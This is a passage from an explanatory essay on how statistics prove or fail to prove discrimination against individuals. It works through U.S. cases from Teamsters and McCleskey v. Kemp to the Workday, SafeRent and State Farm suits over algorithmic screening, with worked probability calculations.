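The company argued that statistics alone could not prove discrimination. Justice Potter Stewart answered that the witnesses had "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life", and that statistics were competent evidence in any event. The government had to prove that discrimination was the company's standard operating procedure, and the Court held that the government had done so.

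Deciding who should get relief was harder. The trial judge had found strong evidence of harm to 30 people and likely harm to four more. He found no evidence either way for over 300 others and gave them the least relief. The Supreme Court ruled that every Black or Hispanic person who had applied for long-distance work after Title VII took effect and been turned down was presumptively entitled to relief, unless the company showed a lawful reason for rejecting that person. Workers who had never applied had to prove that they would have applied if they had not known of the discrimination.

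Stewart gave three reasons for the presumption. A proven pattern makes it more likely that any one rejection was part of it, the employer is by then a proven wrongdoer, and the employer has the records and knows why it rejected people. Only the first concerns probability. The other two are reasons to make the employer bear the uncertainty when nobody can say what happened to a particular applicant.

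The presumption is correct more often when the pattern is stronger. At T.I.M.E.-D.C., where almost no Black or Hispanic applicant got a long-distance job, it was probably correct for most qualified applicants. Judge Frank Easterbrook gave an example of a weaker pattern in *Baylie v. Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago* (2007), a federal appeals court decision. A thousand equally qualified employees, 150 of them Black, apply for 100 promotions. An employer that ignored race would promote about 15 Black employees, but this one promotes ten. If discrimination explains the gap, it denied promotions to five of the 140 Black employees who were passed over, so the probability that any one of the 140 lost a promotion to discrimination is under 4 per cent.

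After the plaintiffs in *Baylie* lost their class action, a suit in which a few people represent many, two of them continued alone, relying on the statistics, and lost. If a court had instead found a pattern on figures like Easterbrook's, with five promotions among 140 people, and applied the presumption, it would have been wrong about 135 of them. Dividing the pay for the five promotions among all 140 would be more accurate, but that is a lost-chance award, which the presumption does not provide.

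An employer with no general practice of discriminating may still have discriminated in a few cases. For that reason, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cooper v. Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond* (1984) that class members who had lost a suit alleging a general pattern of racial discrimination at the bank could still sue over their own treatment.

### Two or three standard deviations

Before a court infers anything from a gap, it has to consider whether luck could have produced it. The usual test comes from a case about jury selection, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) applied it to hiring. Suppose an employer hires n people from a qualified pool in which a fraction p is Black. If race plays no part, the expected number of Black hires is n × p, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the number usually strays by chance, is:

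√(n × p × (1 − p))

With 100 hires from a pool that is 20 per cent Black, the expected number of Black hires is 20 and the standard deviation is 4. Fourteen Black hires would be 1.5 standard deviations below the expected number, which could easily be luck. Ten would be 2.5 standard deviations below. The Court treats a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to doubt that hiring was independent of race.

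Hazelwood, a school district outside St. Louis, hired 405 teachers over two school years, of whom 15 were Black. The government compared this with the teachers in the whole area, including the city, of whom 15.4 per cent were Black. At that rate, about 62 of the hires would have been Black, and the actual number was more than six standard deviations lower. The district wanted to leave out the city, whose schools tried to maintain a half-Black teaching staff. Without the city, the figure was 5.7 per cent, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which labour market was the right comparison.

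Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought fair hiring would have produced perhaps 30 or 40 Black teachers, 15 to 25 more than Hazelwood hired. The appeals court had separately examined 55 rejected Black applicants and found 16 cases of discrimination that the district had not rebutted. Stevens called that finding "remarkably accurate". Courts can seldom check an estimate for a whole group against a count of individual cases.

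The standard deviation test doesn't measure how many people discrimination harmed. An employer that hires 100 people, 10 of them Black when 20 were expected, is 2.5 standard deviations short. So is an employer that hires 10,000 people from the same pool, 1,900 of them Black when 2,000 were expected. But the larger employer gave Black applicants 95 per cent of the jobs they could expect, while the smaller one gave them half. In Easterbrook's example, a third of the expected promotions are missing, but the shortfall is only about 1.5 standard deviations, so a court could put it down to chance.

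### Warren McCleskey's jury

In 1978 a jury in Fulton County, Georgia, convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of two armed robberies and the murder of a white police officer, and he was sentenced to death. His lawyers relied on a study by David Baldus, a law professor, and two colleagues, who had collected data on more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The raw figures were these:

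| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |

Killings of white victims might have been worse on average or more often part of a robbery, so Baldus recorded 230 non-racial facts that might explain the sentences. In a model that adjusted for 39 of them, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The defendant's race mattered much less, multiplying the odds by 1.1.

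The 4.3 figure multiplies the odds of a death sentence, not the probability, although the Court's opinion describes it as "4.3 times as likely". If a murderer would have a 1 per cent chance of a death sentence for killing a Black victim, multiplying the odds by 4.3 raises the chance to about 4 per cent. If the chance would have been 50 per cent, it rises to 81 per cent, less than double. By the formula for the probability of causation, the victim's race would account for at least 76 per cent of death sentences in the first group and at least 38 per cent in the second. Applying the figure to one prisoner therefore requires an estimate of how serious his case was.

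Baldus placed McCleskey's case in the middle range of cases, where juries had a real choice about the sentence. In those cases, 34 per cent of defendants who killed white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 14 per cent of those who killed Black victims.

The trial judge found the study flawed. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed the study was valid and still ruled against McCleskey, five to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, McCleskey had to prove that the decision makers in his own case acted with discriminatory purpose.

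Powell accepted that the Court had inferred intent from statistics in employment and jury selection cases, but said those cases involved fewer decision makers and fewer relevant facts. A new jury decides each capital case and may weigh almost anything about the crime and the defendant, so a figure covering hundreds of juries did not show why one jury decided as it did. Employers can explain a gap, but Georgia could not call jurors to explain their verdict. Because the criminal justice system depends on discretion, he required "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused that discretion.

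McCleskey also argued that the risk of racial bias made his sentence cruel and unusual punishment. Powell replied that the study showed at most a discrepancy that appeared to correlate with race. He worried that accepting the argument would let members of any group challenge any kind of sentence, and said that legislatures were better placed to evaluate such statistics.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, answered that someone facing execution should only have to show an unacceptable risk that race had affected the sentence. He also applied the study to individual defendants, calculating that six of every 11 sentenced to death for killing a white person would have escaped that sentence if the victim had been Black. In the middle range of cases, the figure was 20 of every 34. Both figures exceed one half and use the same arithmetic as the doubling rule in drug cases. Justice Harry Blackmun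 added that of 17 people charged with killing police officers in Fulton County between 1973 and 1979, only McCleskey was sentenced to death. Only one of the others had reached a sentencing hearing, and he had killed a Black officer.

On Brennan's figures, McCleskey could have met the civil standard of proof on but-for causation, but he could not prove discriminatory purpose. The study could not show whether the prosecutor, the jurors or both had valued the victim's life according to race, or whether any of them did so knowingly. Because the majority treated purpose as decisive, a better study of the same kind would not have changed the outcome.

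Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991, and Powell later said that he would change his vote. The Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* describes a 2019 study by Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau, who followed the cases in Baldus's data to their final outcomes. Georgia had executed 22 of the 972 defendants convicted of killing a white victim, 17 times the rate for defendants convicted of killing a Black victim.

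### Laws that admit the statistics

At least three states have since taken up Powell's suggestion. Kentucky passed the first such law in 1998, allowing statistical evidence in capital cases. North Carolina's Racial Justice Act of 2009 let a death row prisoner have his sentence changed to life without parole if race had been a significant factor in decisions to seek or impose the death penalty in his county, his district or the state. He could prove this with statistics, without showing that race had changed his own sentence.

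In 2012 a judge used North Carolina's Racial Justice Act to change Marcus Robinson's death sentence to life in prison. A Michigan State University study of about twenty years of capital cases across the state had found that prosecutors rejected 53 per cent of eligible Black jurors and 26 per cent of the others. Legislators narrowed the law a few months after the ruling. Three more prisoners still won that December, but the legislature repealed the law in 2013. In 2020 the state's supreme court held that the repeal could not cancel claims that prisoners had already filed, and it restored the four life sentences. In February 2025 another judge found that race had tainted jury selection in the case of Hasson Bacote, whose death sentence the governor had already commuted.

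California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 covers all criminal cases and does not require proof of intent. Defendants can use statistics to show that prosecutors charge people of their race more severely than others who committed similar acts in the same county, or that courts sentence them more severely. In 2023 a Contra Costa County judge struck gang allegations from the murder cases of four Black men because prosecutors had brought such allegations disproportionately against Black defendants. The allegations had carried a possible sentence of life without parole. In 2024 a state appeals court held that a Black defendant facing the death penalty in Riverside County was entitled to a hearing, based on county statistics combined with examples of white defendants against whom prosecutors had not sought death for similar crimes. Legislators extended the law in stages to older convictions, and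 since January 2026 it has covered felony convictions of any age.

The North Carolina and California laws both change what a defendant has to prove. Neither requires him to identify a biased person or to prove that he would otherwise have received a lighter sentence. Under North Carolina's law, the pattern itself was the violation, while California's law calls for more comparison with similar defendants.

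### Damages by formula

Civil claimants usually want money, so a court has to decide how much each of them lost. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), a group of employees tried to sue Walmart on behalf of about 1.5 million women. Women held about 70 per cent of its hourly jobs and a third of its management jobs, and local managers had wide discretion over pay and promotion.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, five justices held that the women had too little in common for one class action, because nothing tied together the reasons for millions of separate employment decisions. Justice Antonin Scalia compared their evidence with that in *Teamsters*, where the government had offered about one personal account of discrimination for every eight people it sought relief for. The women had offered one for every 12,500. A regional pay gap might also come from large gaps at only a few stores.

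In Wal-Mart v. Dukes, all nine justices rejected an appeals court's plan to calculate back pay by hearing a sample of claims and applying the results to the whole class. Suppose a court officer examined 1,000 women's claims, found 400 valid and awarded an average of $10,000 for each valid claim. Walmart would then owe $10,000 for 40 per cent of a class of about 1.5 million, or $6 billion. Scalia called this "Trial by Formula". Under Title VII, an employer can avoid back pay by showing that it had a lawful reason for how it treated a worker, and the Court held that a procedural rule for class actions could not take that defence away.

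If the sample were representative, the formula would get Walmart's total bill about right, but some women would receive money they were not owed and others would receive too little. Walmart had a legal right to contest each claim, even if the total was correct.

Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court allowed an average to be used in place of individual proof. Workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted overtime pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which Tyson had not recorded. An industrial engineer analysed 744 videotaped observations and estimated that this took an average of 18 minutes a day in two departments and about 21 minutes in a third. Another expert added these minutes to each worker's timesheets to see who had worked more than 40 hours in a week. The jury awarded $2.9 million.

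Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a sample is acceptable in a class action if each member could have relied on it in a suit of their own. A single Tyson worker could have done so because a 1946 decision about unpaid work lets employees prove their hours by reasonable inference when the employer failed to keep legally required records. The workers in each department also did similar work with similar gear, so the average was a fair estimate for any of them. By contrast, a woman suing Walmart alone could not have won by describing how managers in other stores treated other women.

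An average is therefore most useful when people differ little. Eighteen minutes is probably close to the truth for most workers who wear the same equipment, but a 40 per cent rate of discrimination does not describe any individual woman, because each one either suffered discrimination or did not.

### Some members were harmed, but which?

Noah Zatz (2017), in *Disparate Impact and the Unity of Equality Law*, argues that lawyers should understand group disparities in general this way. He starts from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which established disparate impact. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. About 34 per cent of white men and 12 per cent of Black men in the state had one.

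Suppose that without segregation Black men would have graduated at the white rate of 34 per cent. Of every 100 Black men, 88 had no diploma, and 66 of them would have lacked one anyway. The other 22 lacked one, and so lost the chance of a job, because of their race. Lawyers often describe such figures as harm to a group, but Zatz says that they count harms to individuals whom nobody can identify. Each of the 88 had a 25 per cent probability of being one of the 22, so none could prove his own case with these numbers.

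Zatz's account explains an otherwise puzzling decision, *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Black employees of the state failed a written promotion test more often than white employees, but the state then promoted enough of those who passed that Black candidates had the higher promotion rate overall. The Supreme Court let those who had failed sue anyway. On Zatz's account, the injury was to individuals, so the overall rate did not cure it. Promoting one Black candidate does nothing for another whom the test excluded because of race.

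One objection is that the groups may differ in ways the data omit. Zatz answers it with Easterbrook's example. The employer shows that it promoted only people with diplomas, which 450 of the 850 white applicants and 50 of the 150 Black applicants had. It promoted 90 of the 450 and 10 of the 50, or 20 per cent of the diploma holders in each group, so the claim that it preferred white people fails. But the diploma rule excluded 67 per cent of Black applicants and 47 per cent of white ones, so race may still have kept some Black applicants from being promoted, through its effect on their schooling. Zatz says that each new explanation of this kind moves the effect of race to an earlier point without removing it.

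This argument fails against an employer accused of disparate treatment, because such an employer is liable only for its own use of race. It works better in disparate impact cases, where the claimant does not have to explain why the groups differ and the employer can defend the rule as necessary to the job.

The argument also depends on what counts as being harmed because of one's race. If a child inherits both her race and her poverty from her parents, someone might say that their race harmed her, not her own. Zatz thinks descendants of enslaved people have suffered because of their own race too, but concedes that the question is difficult. He also relies on the fact that a diploma cannot change a person's race, so the argument is weaker for traits that can change. Disability may cause poverty or result from it, so a gap between disabled and non-disabled applicants does not by itself show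 which came first.

### Separating the direct and indirect effects

A claimant may need to know how a characteristic changed the outcome, as well as whether it did. Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2025), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, propose a way to calculate this. Their example is the lawsuit accusing Harvard University of discriminating against Asian American applicants. The plaintiffs alleged that admissions officers gave these applicants lower personality ratings, which led to rejections. The rating is a mediator, a variable through which the characteristic affects the outcome.

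Take a made-up employer whose managers rate staff before deciding on promotions. The men and women are alike in every other relevant way.

| | Share with a low rating | Refused, if rating low | Refused, if rating good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Men | 10% | 60% | 20% |

A woman with a low rating is refused promotion. The probability that she would have had a good rating as a man is 1 − 10/50, or 80 per cent. The probability that a woman in her position would have been promoted with a good rating is 1 − 40/80, or 50 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 40 per cent probability of indirect causation, meaning that she was refused promotion because her sex lowered her rating.

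The total covers every route from her sex to the lost promotion. If her sex lowered her rating, the comparison is with a man with a good rating, and the probability that he would have been promoted is 1 − 20/80, or 75 per cent. If her rating would have been low anyway, the comparison is with a man with a low rating, and the probability is 1 − 60/80, or 25 per cent. Weighting the first probability by 80 per cent and the second by 20 per cent gives a total of 65 per cent. Subtracting the 40 leaves 25 points, which is the probability of direct causation, meaning that she would have lost the promotion because of her sex even with the rating she would have received as a man.

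She meets the civil standard if the law forbids both routes, but not if she can complain only about biased ratings. The ordinary probability of causation, calculated from the overall refusal rates of 60 and 24 per cent, is 60 per cent. It differs from 65 per cent because it covers all the women who were refused, including those with good ratings.

The example also shows how adjusting for a tainted variable can mislead. An employer's expert might compare only men and women with the same rating, arguing that ratings measure merit. That comparison still shows a gap, but it leaves out the harm done to women through ratings that were low because of their sex. Whether to adjust for the rating depends on whether managers gave it fairly, which the table cannot show.

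The method makes strong assumptions. Being a woman must never help anyone get a better rating or a promotion, and the men and women must not differ in any unmeasured way. Whether someone's rating would change with their sex must also be unrelated to how they would fare with each rating. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that even a randomised experiment could not guarantee this last assumption, because nobody can observe the same person under both conditions. They tested the method on simulated data, not on Harvard's records, and it handles only one mediator with two possible values.

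One of their results requires less. The probability of indirect causation cannot exceed the probability that the characteristic changed the mediator, which is 80 per cent in the example. If instead 15 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men had received low ratings, the limit would be 33 per cent. A claimant with only these figures could not then prove that a biased rating had probably cost her the promotion, however heavily the employer relied on ratings.

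## Outcome statistics from deployed models

Hiring software can screen far more people than a personnel officer, so it can produce statistics like those in *Teamsters* and *Hazelwood* on a much larger scale. Suppose a model passes 200 of 1,000 applicants from a protected group and 300 of 1,000 other applicants. Since 1978, American enforcement agencies have judged such results by the selection rate ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate. Here the ratio is 20 per cent divided by 30 per cent, or 0.67. Agencies and courts commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The gap between the pass rates is also about five standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

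If one of the 800 rejected members sues, and the two groups are otherwise comparable, the limits used for drug studies put the probability that she was rejected because of her group between 12.5 and 37.5 per cent. The lower limit is the 100 extra rejections in her group divided by 800. The upper limit is the 300 members of her group who would have passed at the other group's rate, also divided by 800.

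Suppose instead that the employer is more selective, and the model rejects 97 per cent of the protected group and 95 per cent of the others. The ratio of the pass rates, 3 and 5 per cent, falls to 0.6, which is a worse disparity by the agencies' measure. But the probability that the disparity caused a given member's rejection is only between 2 in 97 and 5 in 97, or about 2 to 5 per cent. Group figures therefore prove less about one person when the process is more selective.

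| Rejected, protected group | Rejected, others | Selection rate ratio | Probability for one rejected member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 0.67 | 75–100% |
| 80% | 70% | 0.67 | 12.5–37.5% |
| 97% | 95% | 0.60 | 2–5% |
| 100% | 95% | 0 | 5% |

The agencies' ratio compares pass rates, but a rejected applicant's case depends on failure rates, and in a selective process most people in every group fail. If fewer than a third of the better-treated group pass, the probability that a rejected member of the protected group would otherwise have passed is always below one half. Even if a model rejected every member of the protected group and passed 5 per cent of everyone else, each rejected member would have lost only a 5 per cent chance of passing.

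Data on a million applicants in each group would put the gap beyond doubt, but would not narrow the range of probabilities for one applicant. A claimant has a better chance against a step that most people pass, such as a basic eligibility check, or against a model that flags a few people for investigation. If a fraud model flags 3 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another, the probability that a flagged member of the first group was flagged because of her group is at least 67 per cent. In other cases, she needs evidence about her own file, which re-running the model on it can sometimes provide.

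### Derek Mobley's hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023, in what became the best-known American case about hiring software. Employers use Workday's software to collect and screen job applications. Mobley said that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using it and been rejected every time. He said the requirements for one job, at Hewlett Packard, matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so software might have been able to infer his race and age.

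Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024 but let him file another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She ruled on the second in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Workday argued that the employment statutes did not cover a software vendor. Lin answered that the statutes define an employer to include its agents, and that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates.

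Mobley alleged that Workday's software itself recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and drops everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the employer chose the rule. Lin also asked Workday about a vendor that secretly builds in a filter against graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without the agency rule, then, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that situation.

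On disparate impact, the judge compared Mobley's rejections to one employer turning down 100 qualified applicants who shared his characteristics, and cited *Teamsters*. She distinguished an earlier suit against Uber in which the plaintiff could point only to his own termination. The number and timing of Mobley's rejections, together with his allegations of biased training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications, which was all he had to show at that stage. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

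The strength of 100 rejections as evidence depends partly on how often applications succeed. According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, citing Reuters). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently of the others, about four in 10,000 people who applied 100 times would get no offer.

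But one person's applications are not independent. A hundred different applicants might have little in common besides their race, age or disability, whereas Mobley's applications also shared his degree, his work history and his way of writing a résumé. People also tend to stop applying once they get an offer, so those without offers accumulate long runs of rejections. Lin's comparison was enough to get a lawsuit started, but it would be much weaker as proof at trial.

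A long run of rejections can help a claimant show that his group probably made a difference at least once. If 97 per cent of his group and 95 per cent of other applicants are rejected, each of his rejections has at least a 2 per cent probability of being due to his group. Over 100 such rejections, if the probabilities were independent, the probability that at least one was due to his group would be about 88 per cent. He still could not say which job he had lost, and if his score was far below every threshold, he may have lost none.

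### Being denied a recommendation

Four more applicants over 40 joined Mobley, and he asked to notify others about the age claim. American age discrimination law allows a collective action, which people have to join individually, whereas a class action covers everyone in the class unless they opt out. Lin granted the request in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The collective would consist of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday had "denied employment recommendations".

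Workday replied that it did not recommend anybody, so the collective had no members. Lin pointed to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. She defined the denial of a recommendation in three parts:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
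- Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

She left the parties to work out which grades counted. If only "low" counts and few people receive it, a gap between age groups could reveal a good deal about why one person got that grade. The same kind of gap would reveal much less if anything short of "strong" counts, because most people may then have a grade that counts.

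Workday also objected that some applicants were unqualified and that others had received interviews or offers. Lin answered that the injury was having to compete on unequal terms, a principle the Supreme Court had accepted in the Jacksonville contracting case. An applicant who wanted an order stopping the practice, and who planned to apply through Workday again, did not have to show that she was qualified or would have been hired, though her qualifications might matter if she sought damages. Lin suggested that a trial could first use evidence common to all applicants to decide liability and whether to order changes, and then decide damages person by person. This would keep the case manageable by postponing the hardest question, whether a particular applicant would have been hired, to the damages stage.

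### Sorting the people who joined

Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform during the period, so the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Many of them could not know whether AI had scored them, because employers choose which features to turn on and applicants do not see the grades.

Lin's solution, in the court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), had three stages. Applicants would first list online every employer they had applied to through Workday. An independent administrator would check those employers against Workday's list of customers that had used its AI features, and invite only applicants with a match to join. The parties would then ask the employers what the software had reported about each person. At final certification, the plaintiffs would have to show that Workday's AI had not recommended them.

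The administrator's check covered employers, not individual applications. A person could pass if one of her 50 employers had used the software, even if that employer switched it on after she applied. Only the third stage could establish exposure, and it depended on hundreds of companies that were not defendants.

### Who has to hand over the records

The plaintiffs' lawyers were slow to ask for these records. Workday gave them its customer list in October 2025, but by mid-January, two days before their motion for class certification was due, they had not subpoenaed any outside company. Judge Lin wrote in her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". She cancelled the deadline and ordered them to explain how they would finish the work.

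On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. A party has to produce only what it controls, and Workday's contracts say that customers own their content, as the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) explains. The contracts let Workday disclose customers' data under a court order, and a year earlier Lin had treated that provision as a reason to think Workday could identify the members of the collective. Beeler held that the provision did not give Workday control of the data, because Workday had no right to obtain it on demand.

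Some of the employers that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were meanwhile telling them to get the data from Workday, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a summary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers who defend employers. Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve the issue together.

She also held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected Workday's own bias tests. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data and that the tests were done for legal advice. She found that Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of such testing so that it stays confidential. PYMNTS, summarising another law firm's article, reports that Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its bias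 audits. Maatman and colleagues do not mention this.

The tests most likely to reveal a disparity may be the hardest for claimants to get. A vendor that commissions them through its lawyers can tell customers that it tests for bias without showing a court the results. The plaintiffs did obtain the workforce demographic reports that Workday files with the federal government. Workday uses its own hiring tools, so Beeler thought the reports could be relevant to what the company knew about disparities.

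### Whether the age claim exists

Workday also argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. Federal appeals courts based in Chicago and Atlanta have read the law the same way. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, relying partly on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's longstanding view that the law protects applicants, HR Dive reported. She also dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because it gave no facts about how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities, but she let the plaintiffs try again. They then alleged that the software used gaps in employment and medical leave, which often go with conditions such as cancer and asthma.

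In June the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there, and by early July she had refused to let it appeal the age question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could still appeal after judgment. In a state covered by the federal appeals court in Chicago or Atlanta, the age claim in a similar suit would probably fail before a court considered the statistics.

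### The motions for 2027

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the wider case as a class action. They allege that Workday's tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They say Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so the software favors applicants who resemble current employees. Workday disputes that, saying its tools assess qualifications and its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

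Workday responded on 10 November with a brief opposing class certification and a motion asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored them. It also says there is no single practice to judge, because the three features at issue came from two companies that trained them on different data, and each customer configures them.

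If Workday is right about the scores, the plaintiffs have a problem with exposure, as D.K. may have, and showing a disparity cannot solve it. But evidence is also lacking because employers hold the records, and neither the applicants nor, under Beeler's ruling, Workday can simply retrieve them. Lin put the burden on the plaintiffs in 2025, so missing records will count against them unless she finds a reason to shift it.

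Second, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for them. Such substitutes work, but they make a real gap look smaller. Suppose employers pass 3 per cent of older applicants and 5 per cent of younger ones, the groups are equal in size, and the graduation year puts one person in five in the wrong group. The measured rates become 3.4 and 4.6 per cent, and the selection rate ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.74. An error rate of two in five would raise it to 0.9, which would look harmless.

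According to Workday, the expert also gave no opinion on causation. A disparate impact claim requires proof that the challenged practice caused the disparity, which is a separate question from what caused one plaintiff's rejection. Comparing who got hired cannot easily prove that the software caused a disparity, because recruiters make decisions after the software grades applicants. Comparing the software's grades for each group would be more direct, provided the groups were otherwise comparable. A full assessment has to wait for the plaintiffs' reply.

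Workday's remaining argument provides little evidence that its software was harmless. Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who sue over rejections would report them from both kinds of employer even if the software did harm. If it lowered an applicant's chances from 5 to 3 per cent, she would still be rejected or hear nothing almost every time from both. Comparing the two groups of employers could work as a natural experiment, but an analyst would need the pass rates of all applicants at both.

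Lin will hear the plaintiffs' motion and Workday's on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but each would have to pay an expert to analyse data they may never get.

### SafeRent and State Farm

Two cases outside employment began with less data. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers much of a tenant's rent. In 2021 a building turned her down after SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a low score. She and another applicant sued in 2022, arguing that the score relied on credit history and ignored their vouchers, which made them much safer tenants than their credit suggested. They had no breakdown of SafeRent's scores by race, so they relied on general figures showing that Black and Hispanic Americans have lower credit scores on average and are more likely to hold vouchers.

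In 2023 a federal judge let the main housing discrimination claims against SafeRent go ahead. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing, and in November 2024 the court approved a payment of about $2.3 million. SafeRent also agreed to stop using its scores for voucher holders for five years unless an outside expert validated them. Because the case settled, no one had to establish which applicants would have got the flat if their scores had been fairer. The applicants' claim was also more specific than Mobley's, because they could name the piece of information they thought the model should have counted.

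Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer State Farm in 2022 over its handling of a hail damage claim. Her lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. Black customers were 39 per cent more likely than white customers to report having to submit extra paperwork, and 20 per cent more likely to report dealing with the company at least three times before it approved a claim. She argued that fraud-detection software caused these differences. In September 2023 a judge dismissed part of the suit but let a disparate impact claim proceed to discovery.

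The survey is closer to evidence about outcomes than general credit figures, though it relies on customers' memories and did not observe the software. Its numbers would not prove one customer's case either. If Black and white customers were otherwise alike, the 39 per cent higher rate of extra paperwork among Black customers implies that at least 28 per cent of those who had to send it would not have had to if they were white. For repeated dealings with the company, the minimum is 17 per cent. Huskey would still need to show why her own claim was delayed.

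All three cases survived motions to dismiss, at least in part, with indirect statistics, because plaintiffs at that stage need only a plausible inference.

### What federal agencies have stopped doing

In 2024 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) backed Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. It cited its guidance on measuring the effects of hiring software, but later deleted that guidance. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. That September, the EEOC told staff to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money.

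Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, as Mobley's case shows, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. They have mainly lost the EEOC as an investigator. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anybody sues, whereas a private claimant must first file a plausible complaint and then litigate to get the data.

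### Are algorithms easier to prove a case against?

Some legal scholars argue that disparity is easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decisions than when people do. *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* supports them. The women suing Walmart could not sue as a class because thousands of managers had used their own judgment, so there was no common practice to test. The Supreme Court said a biased test given to every applicant would have been different, and Judge Lin relied on that passage when she let Workday's applicants proceed together. Software also usually records a score for every applicant, so an expert can compare the scores of older and younger applicants without guessing what each recruiter was thinking.

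The advantage depends on getting the grades and having a single system to examine. Workday's customers hold its grades, and each may have configured the software differently. A single employer that built its own model and kept its results would be much easier to investigate. Employers and vendors may also not record protected characteristics, often out of caution. An investigator looking at human decisions would lack the same data, but at a small firm she could ask the people who worked there.

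Even complete grades would prove only the gap between the groups, not which of the rejected applicants would otherwise have passed.

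## Matched comparators and paired tests

Another way to show how a protected characteristic affected one applicant is to compare her with someone who differs in that characteristic but is the same in every other way that matters. Lawyers call that person a comparator. If a 55-year-old and a 30-year-old with the same qualifications apply for the same job and only the 30-year-old gets an interview, that suggests age made the difference.

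### How alike is alike enough?

American claimants without direct proof of an employer's motive usually follow three steps that the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The claimant first presents facts that suggest discrimination, often including a comparator. The employer then gives a lawful reason for its decision, and the claimant tries to show that this reason is a pretext.

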